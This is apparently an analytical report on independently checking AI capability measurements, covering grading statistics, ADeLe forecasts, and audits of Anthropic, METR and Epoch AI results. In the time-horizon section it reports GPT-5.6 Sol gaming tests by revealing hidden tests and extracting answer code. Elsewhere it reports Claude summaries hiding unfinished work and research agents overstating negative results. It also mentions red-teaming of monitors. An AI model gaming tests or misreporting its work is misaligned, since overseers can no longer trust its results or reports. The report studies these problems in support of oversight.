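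Detecting rare harmful behavior takes far larger samples. A model that does something harmful in 5% of cases still has about a 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of showing no harm in 60 independent trials. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the rate of harm after n trials without harm is 3/n. It takes about 300 such trials to bring the limit down to 1%, and about 3,000 to reach 0.1%. Sixty variations on one scenario count for fewer than 60 trials because they aren't fully independent.

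These limits assume that somebody would notice every harmful outcome. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that carry out transactions, the grading model detected only about a fifth of the known fault patterns, and it reported a fault rate of zero for one batch of conversations. The study concludes that, without independent human data, such a zero puts no limit on the true rate. An evaluator can learn only from human labels how likely a grader is to catch a harmful outcome. If that probability were 0.2, no alarms in 60 trials would allow a harmful rate of up to about 24%.

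### How many human labels a model grader saves

Human grading is slow and expensive, especially when only experts can judge the answers. One way to reduce it is to have an outside model grade thousands of answers and correct its mistakes with a few human labels. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that this saves little human grading when the grader is no better than the model it grades.

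In one method for pass-or-fail grades, a person labels a random sample of answers, and an automated grader marks both that sample and a much larger set. The evaluator takes the grader's average over the large set, then adds the average of the human grade minus the grader's grade on the labelled sample. The resulting estimate is correct on average even if the grader is biased. More machine grades make the first average more precise, but only more human labels make the correction more precise.

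The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the human grades and the grader's. Even with unlimited machine grades, each human label does the work of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. Dorner and colleagues show that no other unbiased method can beat a well-tuned version of this one, provided that the labelled answers are a random sample and the method doesn't model what makes particular tasks hard.

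By their main theorem, if the grader agrees with the correct grades at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the subject succeeds, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5. The grader can then at most halve the number of labels needed for the same precision. On questions with two possible answers, the grader's agreement rate equals its accuracy, so the upper limit means that the grader is no more accurate than the subject.

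Suppose a subject gets 90 of 100 answers right and the grader also makes ten mistakes. In the best case, the grader catches all ten wrong answers but also rejects ten right ones, so half of its alarms are false. Here ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is as informative as 1.8 labels would be without the grader. If the grader instead misses five wrong answers and rejects five right ones, ρ² is 0.20 and the figure falls to 1.25. When the grader and the subject make equally many mistakes, the best-case figure is twice the subject's success rate, so it can approach two but never exceed it.

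A high agreement rate doesn't help by itself. A grader that passed every answer would also agree with the correct grades on 90 of the 100, but it would save no labels.

The savings in practice were even smaller. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving on MMLU and found that it exceeded a factor of two only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compare pairs of chatbot answers, it stayed below two for all six models that GPT-4 graded. Letting the grader give a probability instead of a pass or fail helped on MMLU, but the factor was still below two when Llama 3.1 405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5.

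These models are now old, but the theorem depends on how the grader compares with the subject, not on how good either is. A newly released model is often among the best available, so a grader that makes many fewer mistakes may not exist. The limit is looser for weaker subjects. If the grader makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the subject, it can reduce the number of labels needed by up to a factor of eight.

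The margin of error also depends on the method of correction. In the example with 200 human labels, the Rogan–Gladen correction had a margin of about ten points either way. If those 200 answers had been a random sample, the human grades alone would have given a margin of about six points, and combining them with the machine grades would have given about five. The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse because it uses the labels only to estimate the grader's error rates. It doesn't use the share of labelled answers that were correct, which is itself an estimate of the success rate.

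Lee and colleagues worked out when their correction is worth using. If a grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal and machine grades are unlimited, both must exceed about 85% for the correction to beat human grading alone. At 90%, it does so only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven graders they assessed on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On the easier AlpacaEval benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

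An evaluator could get around these limits, and bring the cost per subject towards zero, by measuring a grader's error rates once and reusing them for many subjects, but only if the grader behaves the same way with every model's answers (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*). Dorner and colleagues reject that assumption in general, because a grader's bias can vary widely between models. Because of self-bias, for example, error rates measured on other models' answers are a poor guide to how a model grades its own. Pooling several models' grades doesn't remove the need for human labels either, because models share many mistakes.

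The theorem also assumes that grading an answer is about as hard as producing one. This assumption fails when a program can grade an answer by running a spreadsheet formula and comparing the result with a known value. Suppose the subject succeeds 80% of the time and the program misgrades 1% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. Then ρ² is 0.94, and each human label can be as informative as about 16 without the program.

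Checkers that models write are often much worse. With the average error rates that Yin and colleagues measured for GPT-6 Astra's checkers, ρ² is 0.25 for the same subject, so each human label is worth only about 1.3 labels used without the checker. The Rogan–Gladen formula would correct the observed average of 55% to the true 80%, but it couldn't show which tasks had checkers that rejected every solution. Human time is probably better spent reading and repairing the checkers than labeling more answers, because a repaired checker can grade any number of answers.

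### Predicting results on new tasks

Even perfectly graded tests might predict little about other work. A test's *predictive validity* is how well its scores forecast results on other tasks. To measure it, an evaluator freezes the map, collects tasks from people who haven't seen it, and matches each task to an entry before the model attempts the task. That entry's success rate is the forecast.

The map should at least beat a forecast that gives every task the model's overall average. Suppose a model succeeds at 95% of tasks in one area and 55% in another, and a user has equal numbers of each. Forecasting 75% for every task gives a Brier score of 0.19, and forecasting the right rate for each area gives 0.15. A map that had the first area right but put the second at 75% would score 0.17, so it would be useful for choosing tasks despite the 20-point error. If a map puts its areas in the right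 order but sets the rates too high, the correction that Xiao and colleagues used on trivia questions may fix the rates.

A tougher comparison is with forecasts that don't come from the model being tested. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for making them, called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". It rates each question from 0 to "5 or more" on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a task is and how long it would take a competent person. The method also records how hard the answer is to guess, since a model that knows nothing still has a 25% chance of getting a four-option multiple-choice question right.

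GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, using written descriptions and examples for each level. Five people checked its ratings by rating a sample of the questions and agreeing on a level for each. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers usually consider 0.7 good.

Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 models on the questions. They define a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that demand no more on any other scale than on that one. For example, Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the questions in that calculation correctly. If the test repeated its 699 hardest questions 500 times, that percentage would fall below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3. This is an advantage over a plain pass rate in a self-map, which the test writer can change by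 choosing harder or easier tasks.

A profile of abilities can also explain a forecast. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task's demands on those scales are 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the task demands 4.

For more accurate forecasts, the researchers trained a simple statistical model for each language model to predict its probability of success from a question's 19 ratings. They compared them with a copy of Llama 3.1 8B trained to make the same prediction from the question's wording. The table shows averages weighted toward the stronger models. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates.

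| Questions to predict | AUROC, ratings | AUROC, trained Llama | Calibration error, ratings | Calibration error, trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks used in training | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1 point | 4 points |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 2 points | 8 points |

On new benchmarks, the AUROC of the rating-based forecasts fell to 0.75, with a calibration error of about four points. The trained Llama's performance dropped much more. It had probably learned features of the wording that stopped being useful when the tasks changed, whereas the ratings mean the same thing on every task. The rating-based forecasts also took only four seconds to train on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for Llama.

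*ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of the research, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B will succeed on new tasks. That is good but less impressive than it looks, because the two models answered 71% and 68% of all the questions correctly, and always predicting success would have been about as accurate as those figures.

These forecasts are hard to compare with a model's own because the available figures come from different tests. When Xiao and colleagues trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own success from MMLU questions alone, the AUROC was 0.75 and 0.76. Both are well below 0.84, but ADeLe's questions range from simple date arithmetic to olympiad mathematics, and such wide variation in difficulty makes passes easier to separate from failures. A fair comparison would give both forecasters the same graded results, then ask them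 to predict results on the same new tasks.

There is still good reason to expect the external scales to hold up, because Xiao and colleagues found that models were hardly better than outsiders at predicting their own success from a question. A forecaster that ignores self-knowledge therefore loses very little accuracy. Factual questions may be an exception, since Ashuach and colleagues found that models' hidden states gave a small advantage there. An evaluator could test for this advantage by checking whether adding the model's advance confidence to the 19 ratings improves the forecasts.

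ADeLe isn't wholly independent of the models it assesses, because GPT-4o rated the questions and was also one of the 15 models. GPT-4o was the easiest model to predict, with an AUROC of 0.88, but the AUROC for Llama 3.1 405B was 0.87, so using GPT-4o as a rater probably made little difference. The drop on new benchmarks is a bigger concern, because it was largest for reasoning models, at 0.05 to 0.11. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough for the best models. Today's models are stronger than any of the 15, so the method would need harder questions to map their limits.

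The battery also consists of written questions, few of which resemble an agent's work. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues built on it to study propensities, which suggests how the approach might extend to what a model tends to do. Predicting an agent's success on a long task would probably also require scales for its tools and the number of steps.

### Whether an entry measures what its name claims

GPT-4o's map of itself lists a correct answer about folding paper as a sign of strong spatial reasoning. The answer was graded correctly, but the task may test knowledge of common folding patterns instead. This is a question of *construct validity*, the extent to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Construct validity is separate from grading accuracy, so regrading the answer would not show which ability the task tests.

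Human-made tests often have the same weakness. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences with the help of 29 experts. Almost every paper had a weakness in at least one area. About 78% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured that ability, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

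Several of the problems they describe could easily arise in a self-map:

- A task may require a second skill. About a fifth of the benchmarks demanded a structured format, such as the data format JSON, which can itself be hard for a model. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the format separately and allowing retries.
- The questions may be an unrepresentative sample. Problems from a mathematics exam that bans calculators have numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so success on them wouldn't predict success with larger numbers.
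- The model may have seen the answers in training. Scores on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, fell significantly when researchers wrote similar new ones.
- A label may claim too much. GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics problems, in the reviewers' judgement, but needs more support as a test of "logical reasoning".

An evaluator can test a label by looking at related tasks. If the origami task measures spatial reasoning, GPT-4o should do about as well on other spatial tasks. Psychologists call such a match *convergent validity*. GPT-4o's pass rate was much lower on moving and navigating than on step-by-step instructions, so "explains familiar procedures" seems to be the better label. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups of tasks may differ in difficulty and many of the grades came from a lenient judge.

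ADeLe's ratings offer a more direct test because they show what each question demands. In the *Nature* version of the study, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) compared four benchmarks that supposedly all test reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy part of a set of olympiad mathematics problems, 59.1% on the science questions of GPQA and 13.3% on the hard olympiad problems. Depending on which score they saw, a reader could have concluded that the model reasons very well or hardly at all.

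The ratings account for most of the differences. The model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2. A typical GSM8K problem requires levels of 2, 1 and 0, while the hard olympiad problems require about 4 and sometimes 5. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easy olympiad problems, but the model did slightly worse on GPQA because it also requires a lot of scientific knowledge. Recording GPQA as a test of reasoning would therefore make gaps in the model's knowledge look like weak reasoning.

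The benchmarks' own labels were often unreliable. A set of civil service exam questions labeled as a test of logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other scales. Several tests of reasoning about time covered such a narrow range of difficulty that they could hardly have distinguished a good model from a very good one. An evaluator could rate a self-map's tasks in the same way and rename any entry whose main demand doesn't match its label. Because the ratings come from a model, people should also check a sample of them.

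### When the outside answers are wrong

All of these checks treat somebody's answers as correct, but people make mistakes. Yin and colleagues, for example, found defects in published agent tests. Experts can also disagree about matters of judgement. When two reviewers working with Bean and colleagues assessed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Errors in the outside answers matter most when a model's success rate is high. Suppose an expert misjudges 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. A model with a true success rate of 80% would appear to succeed 77% of the time, which is a tolerable error. A model with a true success rate of 98% would appear to fail about seven times in 100, and about five of those failures would be the expert's mistakes. The map would then show a weakness that mostly doesn't exist. If a model never gave a harmful answer,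 an expert with the same error rate would still label 5% of its answers harmful.

A second expert should regrade every answer the first expert failed and a random sample of those the first expert passed. Regrading only the failures would push the score too high, because it would correct false failures but leave false passes in place. If the experts still disagree after discussing an answer, the evaluator can record the disagreement in the map or leave the task out, but should set the rule before seeing how it affects the score.

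Lee and colleagues assume that people don't disagree or have already settled their disagreements, so their correction can make a grader match the human labels but can't fix errors in them. Dorner and colleagues also apply their theorem to people. If the majority label from hired annotators is less accurate than the model being tested, their labels are worth little compared with correct ones. For the strongest models in specialised fields, this could rule out most of the people an evaluator could afford to hire.

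Even imperfect outside answers have an advantage over the model's own. Grading a model against its own answers tends to raise its score, because it repeats many of its mistakes and they are marked correct. It is less likely to repeat an outside expert's mistakes, so errors in the expert's answer key more often lower the score. This may not hold for a published benchmark that the model saw in training, because it may have memorised the wrong answers along with the right ones. New tasks with unpublished answers avoid that problem.

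## Independent checks of self-measured abilities in practice

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. By this measure, Claude "led" less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. The index resembles a capability self-map because an agent built on Claude rated the tasks. It is hard to check because the tasks are the company's private work and outsiders can't draw a random sample of them.

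### How Anthropic measured Claude's share

The index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the definitions. At level 0, AI plays no part in a task. At level 3, it does large parts of the task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it would find a problem, plan the work, build and test a solution, and put it into use, all without human involvement. Anthropic found no area of its research where Claude works at level 5.

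In August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher, and at least 64% was at level 3, just below the cutoff for the headline figure. Claude's share would rise to about 32% if one in ten of the level 3 tasks belonged at level 4, and fall to about 20% if a quarter of the tasks rated level 4 belonged at level 3. The two levels differ in how closely a person directed the work, which may be hard to judge from Slack messages and other internal records.

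According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, Anthropic sampled 20% of activities each week in July, and the Claude-based agent catalogued 15,000 tasks. With that many independent tasks, the sampling error on a share of 26% would be less than one percentage point either way. But a larger sample wouldn't correct the error from a rater that consistently gives Claude too much credit.

Anthropic also compared these tasks with a set from January and found no increase in entirely new kinds of work done by people. This matters because people may move on to new work as Claude takes over the old. An index built on the old tasks would then rise even if people still led as large a share of all the work.

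If the agent often mistook lower-level work for level 4, it should have reported more than 1% in February too. A constant rate of false ratings therefore can't explain the rise, provided that Anthropic used the same procedure for both months. But the error rate could have grown if more of the work in August was close to the level 4 threshold.

The ratings may favour Claude, because models sometimes prefer their own work and Claude may have written some of the records that the agent read. Redwood's researcher found that Claude's summaries of long tasks could hide what it had left undone. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

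An outsider can check whether the scale makes sense and, if other companies publish similar figures, compare the trends. To check the 26% itself, an outsider would need access to the records, so that people could rate a random sample of tasks and ask the supervisors how much direction they had given. The outsider would also need to know how Anthropic weights the tasks. If Claude led 26 one-hour tasks and people led 74 five-hour tasks, Claude's share would be 26% of the tasks but under 7% of the hours.

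Anthropic's oversight figures raise a similar problem. An automated system reviews what Anthropic's agents have done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and roughly 50 of the highest-priority ones reach a person. Reading those 50 doesn't show how many harmful actions the system misses. People would have to read some unflagged transcripts or try to get past the system themselves to find that out. METR's *Featured Research* lists an exercise that took the second approach, in which METR attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026.

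### Outside researchers with inside data

METR later examined Anthropic's research much more closely. From mid-August to late October 2026, it studied how fast the company's models were improving and how much of any acceleration came from AI. AI's contribution to acceleration is different from the share of tasks that Claude leads, because Claude could lead many small tasks without speeding up the research overall, or speed it up considerably by assisting people who stay in charge.

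METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on data that the public can't see, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, training records, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. The blogger thezvi quotes the list of data in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

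METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's own index of benchmark results showed a 1.9-fold acceleration, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with much uncertainty. People told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant and less by working autonomously.

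Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure for their own work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's most capable internal model said in informal polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and individual productivity differs from the company's speed.

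A simple calculation shows how far apart individual and company speed can be. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. Making 55% of the work 12 times faster would only double the overall speed, because the other 45% would then take up most of the time. This doesn't show that the employees were right about their own work, but a large gain for individuals is compatible with a much smaller one for the company.

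METR's estimate also has limits that better access could not remove. The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate progress on other work. The earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

Readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but said they were necessary to avoid giving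 other developers a roadmap.

### Criticism of developers' risk reports

Besides the sabotage report, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report. The review, from May, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. People's reports about how much AI helps them therefore need checking, just as models' reports about themselves do.

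METR also criticised the report for overlooking the risk that AI could speed up research substantially before it can do all of the work by itself. Evidence against full automation therefore doesn't rule out a dangerous acceleration.

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said by August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This disagreement matters even though both organisations considered the immediate risk low, because an early warning is meant to prompt action before the risk is high.

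### Research graded by the people who posed the question

Outsiders can test research ability without a company's private records if they have research questions of their own. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as they would a submission to a leading conference. The answers weren't online, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

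One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when new data in a table differs from the data a model was built for. Each agent had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and access to computers for experiments. The questions contained no hints about promising approaches.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments, but they failed at research judgement. Most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. The agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments and presented the negative results as substantial findings.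 The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

The agents also judged their own work, with the help of a separate subagent that saw only the finished paper. In about 15 rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems that the human experts later identified. The rejections alone don't show good self-assessment, because a reviewer that rejected every paper would have given the same verdicts. Testing the reviewer would require some papers that deserved acceptance.

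Even accurate reviews helped little, because the agents responded to serious criticism mainly by adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside AI reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. The main difference between the experts and the AI reviewers was that the experts recognised which faults mattered most.

The results are compatible with Anthropic's index, because Claude may be able to lead many tasks that researchers define for it and still fail at an open question where it must decide what evidence would be convincing. Kirgis and colleagues note that nobody knows how much frontier AI development depends on such open-ended research.

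Two papers are too few to give a success rate, and the grading wasn't blind. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach to the question. They were independent of Anthropic, but they co-authored the evaluation, so they weren't independent of the people running the test. Still, the scores were so low that a modest bias would hardly have changed the verdict. When the researchers repeated one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and different software, most of the same failures appeared. They plan further tests with newer models.

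Blind peer review is also an imperfect check. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of ten is accepted is 89%. An accepted paper is therefore weak evidence of a system's ability unless the developer discloses how many it submitted.

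### Three time horizons for one model

An independent organisation can choose the tasks and run the tests itself and still fail to get a clear result. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated.

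| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some tasks, the model submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Discarding these attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the upper limit of the interval rose to more than five years of full-time work.

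METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. That suits a user who wants to delegate work, since a program that only passes the tests is no use. But it may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. Counting cheating as success may overstate that ability, since breaking into a test doesn't show that the model can do the task. A capability self-map should record such attempts separately, and the ability to get around tests may also belong among the risks.

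METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion relied partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so it was not entirely independent of the developer.

OpenAI gave METR access to the model's unedited reasoning and to a "railfree" version. In return, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, and that both sides understood the review to be about confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

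### Developers' scores that outsiders could reproduce

Outside checks are sometimes consistent with what developers report. Epoch AI ran eight models on GPQA Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, and compared the results with the scores in developers' publications. It chose the best model it had tested from each developer, and all eight models were released between 2023 and 2025.

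| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 points |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 points |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 points |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 points |

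None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. (Mistral had not published a score, so its figure comes from another evaluator whose results it endorsed.) The comparison is good evidence against large exaggerations on this benchmark, but it could easily miss small ones. With a standard error of two to three points, a single model's score would have to differ by about four to six points to count as significant.

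The seven scores that developers published averaged 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's, and six of the seven were higher. If the results are treated as independent, the 95% interval runs from about one point too low to three points too high. The data are consistent with either no exaggeration or a small, common exaggeration.

The two sets of scores also come from the same questions and answer key, so memorised answers would raise both, and the scores would still agree. Repeating a test can show that a developer ran it properly, but not that the test is valid.

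GPQA Diamond results are also easy for outsiders to check, because the questions are public, the answers are definite, and anyone who can use the model can repeat the test. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's index this way without the company's cooperation.

### What a check needs to be independent

Each of these checks was independent in some respects and not in others.

| Check | Who chose the tasks | Who ran them | Who graded or interpreted the results | Who controlled publication |
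|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | Anthropic, from its own work | Anthropic | A Claude-based agent | Anthropic |
| METR's study at Anthropic | Mostly Anthropic, through its benchmarks and records | Anthropic | METR | METR, subject to Anthropic's redactions |
| Kirgis and colleagues | The researchers and the papers' authors | The researchers | The papers' authors | The researchers |
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | METR | METR | METR, subject to OpenAI's approval |
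| Epoch AI's comparison | The benchmark's creators | Epoch AI | The benchmark's answer key | Epoch AI |

Someone other than the subject model or its developer should choose the tasks, preferably ones that neither has seen. Kirgis and colleagues came closest to this. METR also used its own tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model could find the hidden tests. The checker therefore also needs to control the environment, read a sample of the attempts, and decide beforehand how to count cheating.

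Graders should be independent of the model, able to judge the work, and without a stake in the outcome. Such graders are hard to find for specialised research, because the people who understand a question best have often published their own answer to it. A second expert with no connection to the evaluation could grade some of the same work.

Checkers with deeper access tend to be less free to publish what they find. Epoch AI needed no confidential information and released its figures for anyone to use. METR saw far more at Anthropic but could show the public much less of its evidence. The access other users have is usually enough to check an ordinary entry, such as spreadsheet formulas, but it may not be enough for an entry about risk. METR says that traditional tests before release cannot establish whether a model has learned to hide misbehaviour from monitors, because this requires deep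 access to a company's internal systems.

A checker with deep access should at least be free to publish its overall conclusion, say what the developer withheld, and explain how much the conclusion depends on the withheld material. METR had roughly these rights at Anthropic. A stronger arrangement would let a second organisation examine the redacted evidence, so the public wouldn't have to rely on one evaluator's judgement.

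Money can also compromise a checker. METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR's funding comes mainly from private philanthropies, but that the major AI companies give it free computing credits. A developer that disliked a report could in principle withdraw the credits or, more seriously, its cooperation. Some evidence suggests that this risk hasn't kept METR from being critical. It rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's February report, and Anthropic later gave it what METR called unprecedented access.

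A check also needs to state which models it covers, because a result can be sound but of little use for judging the model a company is using now. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* applies only to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and states that it doesn't cover Claude Mythos Preview. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times, while METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

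Some old results can still be useful for a new version. An evaluator could rerun a random sample from each area whenever the model, its tools or its safeguards change, and repeat the whole test in areas where the results have shifted. For dangerous abilities, the developer would have to do this before using the old entry to decide which safeguards the new version needs.

### Promises and legal duties

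Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the automation index. OpenAI has also pledged to bring in embedded evaluators. METR's 11-week study was separate from Anthropic's plan and began earlier, but McCandlish cites it as an example of why such evaluators are useful.

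This could solve the problem of access for the automation index, because the evaluators could rate a sample of tasks themselves. How much the public learns will depend on whether the evaluators can publish an unfavourable result even if the company objects. Continuous access would also help with the problem of expiry, since evaluators could examine a new model while the company is still deciding how to use it.

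These promises are voluntary, but some outside checks have a legal basis. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act commits signatories to use independent external evaluators for the most capable models, with some exceptions.

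In an annual audit, the auditor might confirm that a company followed its stated procedure for rating Claude's work without rating any of that work again. A yearly schedule is also slow for a measure that rose from less than 1% to 26% in six months. Audits could make companies keep better records and follow their own rules, but someone would still have to test the current model to check a particular capability.
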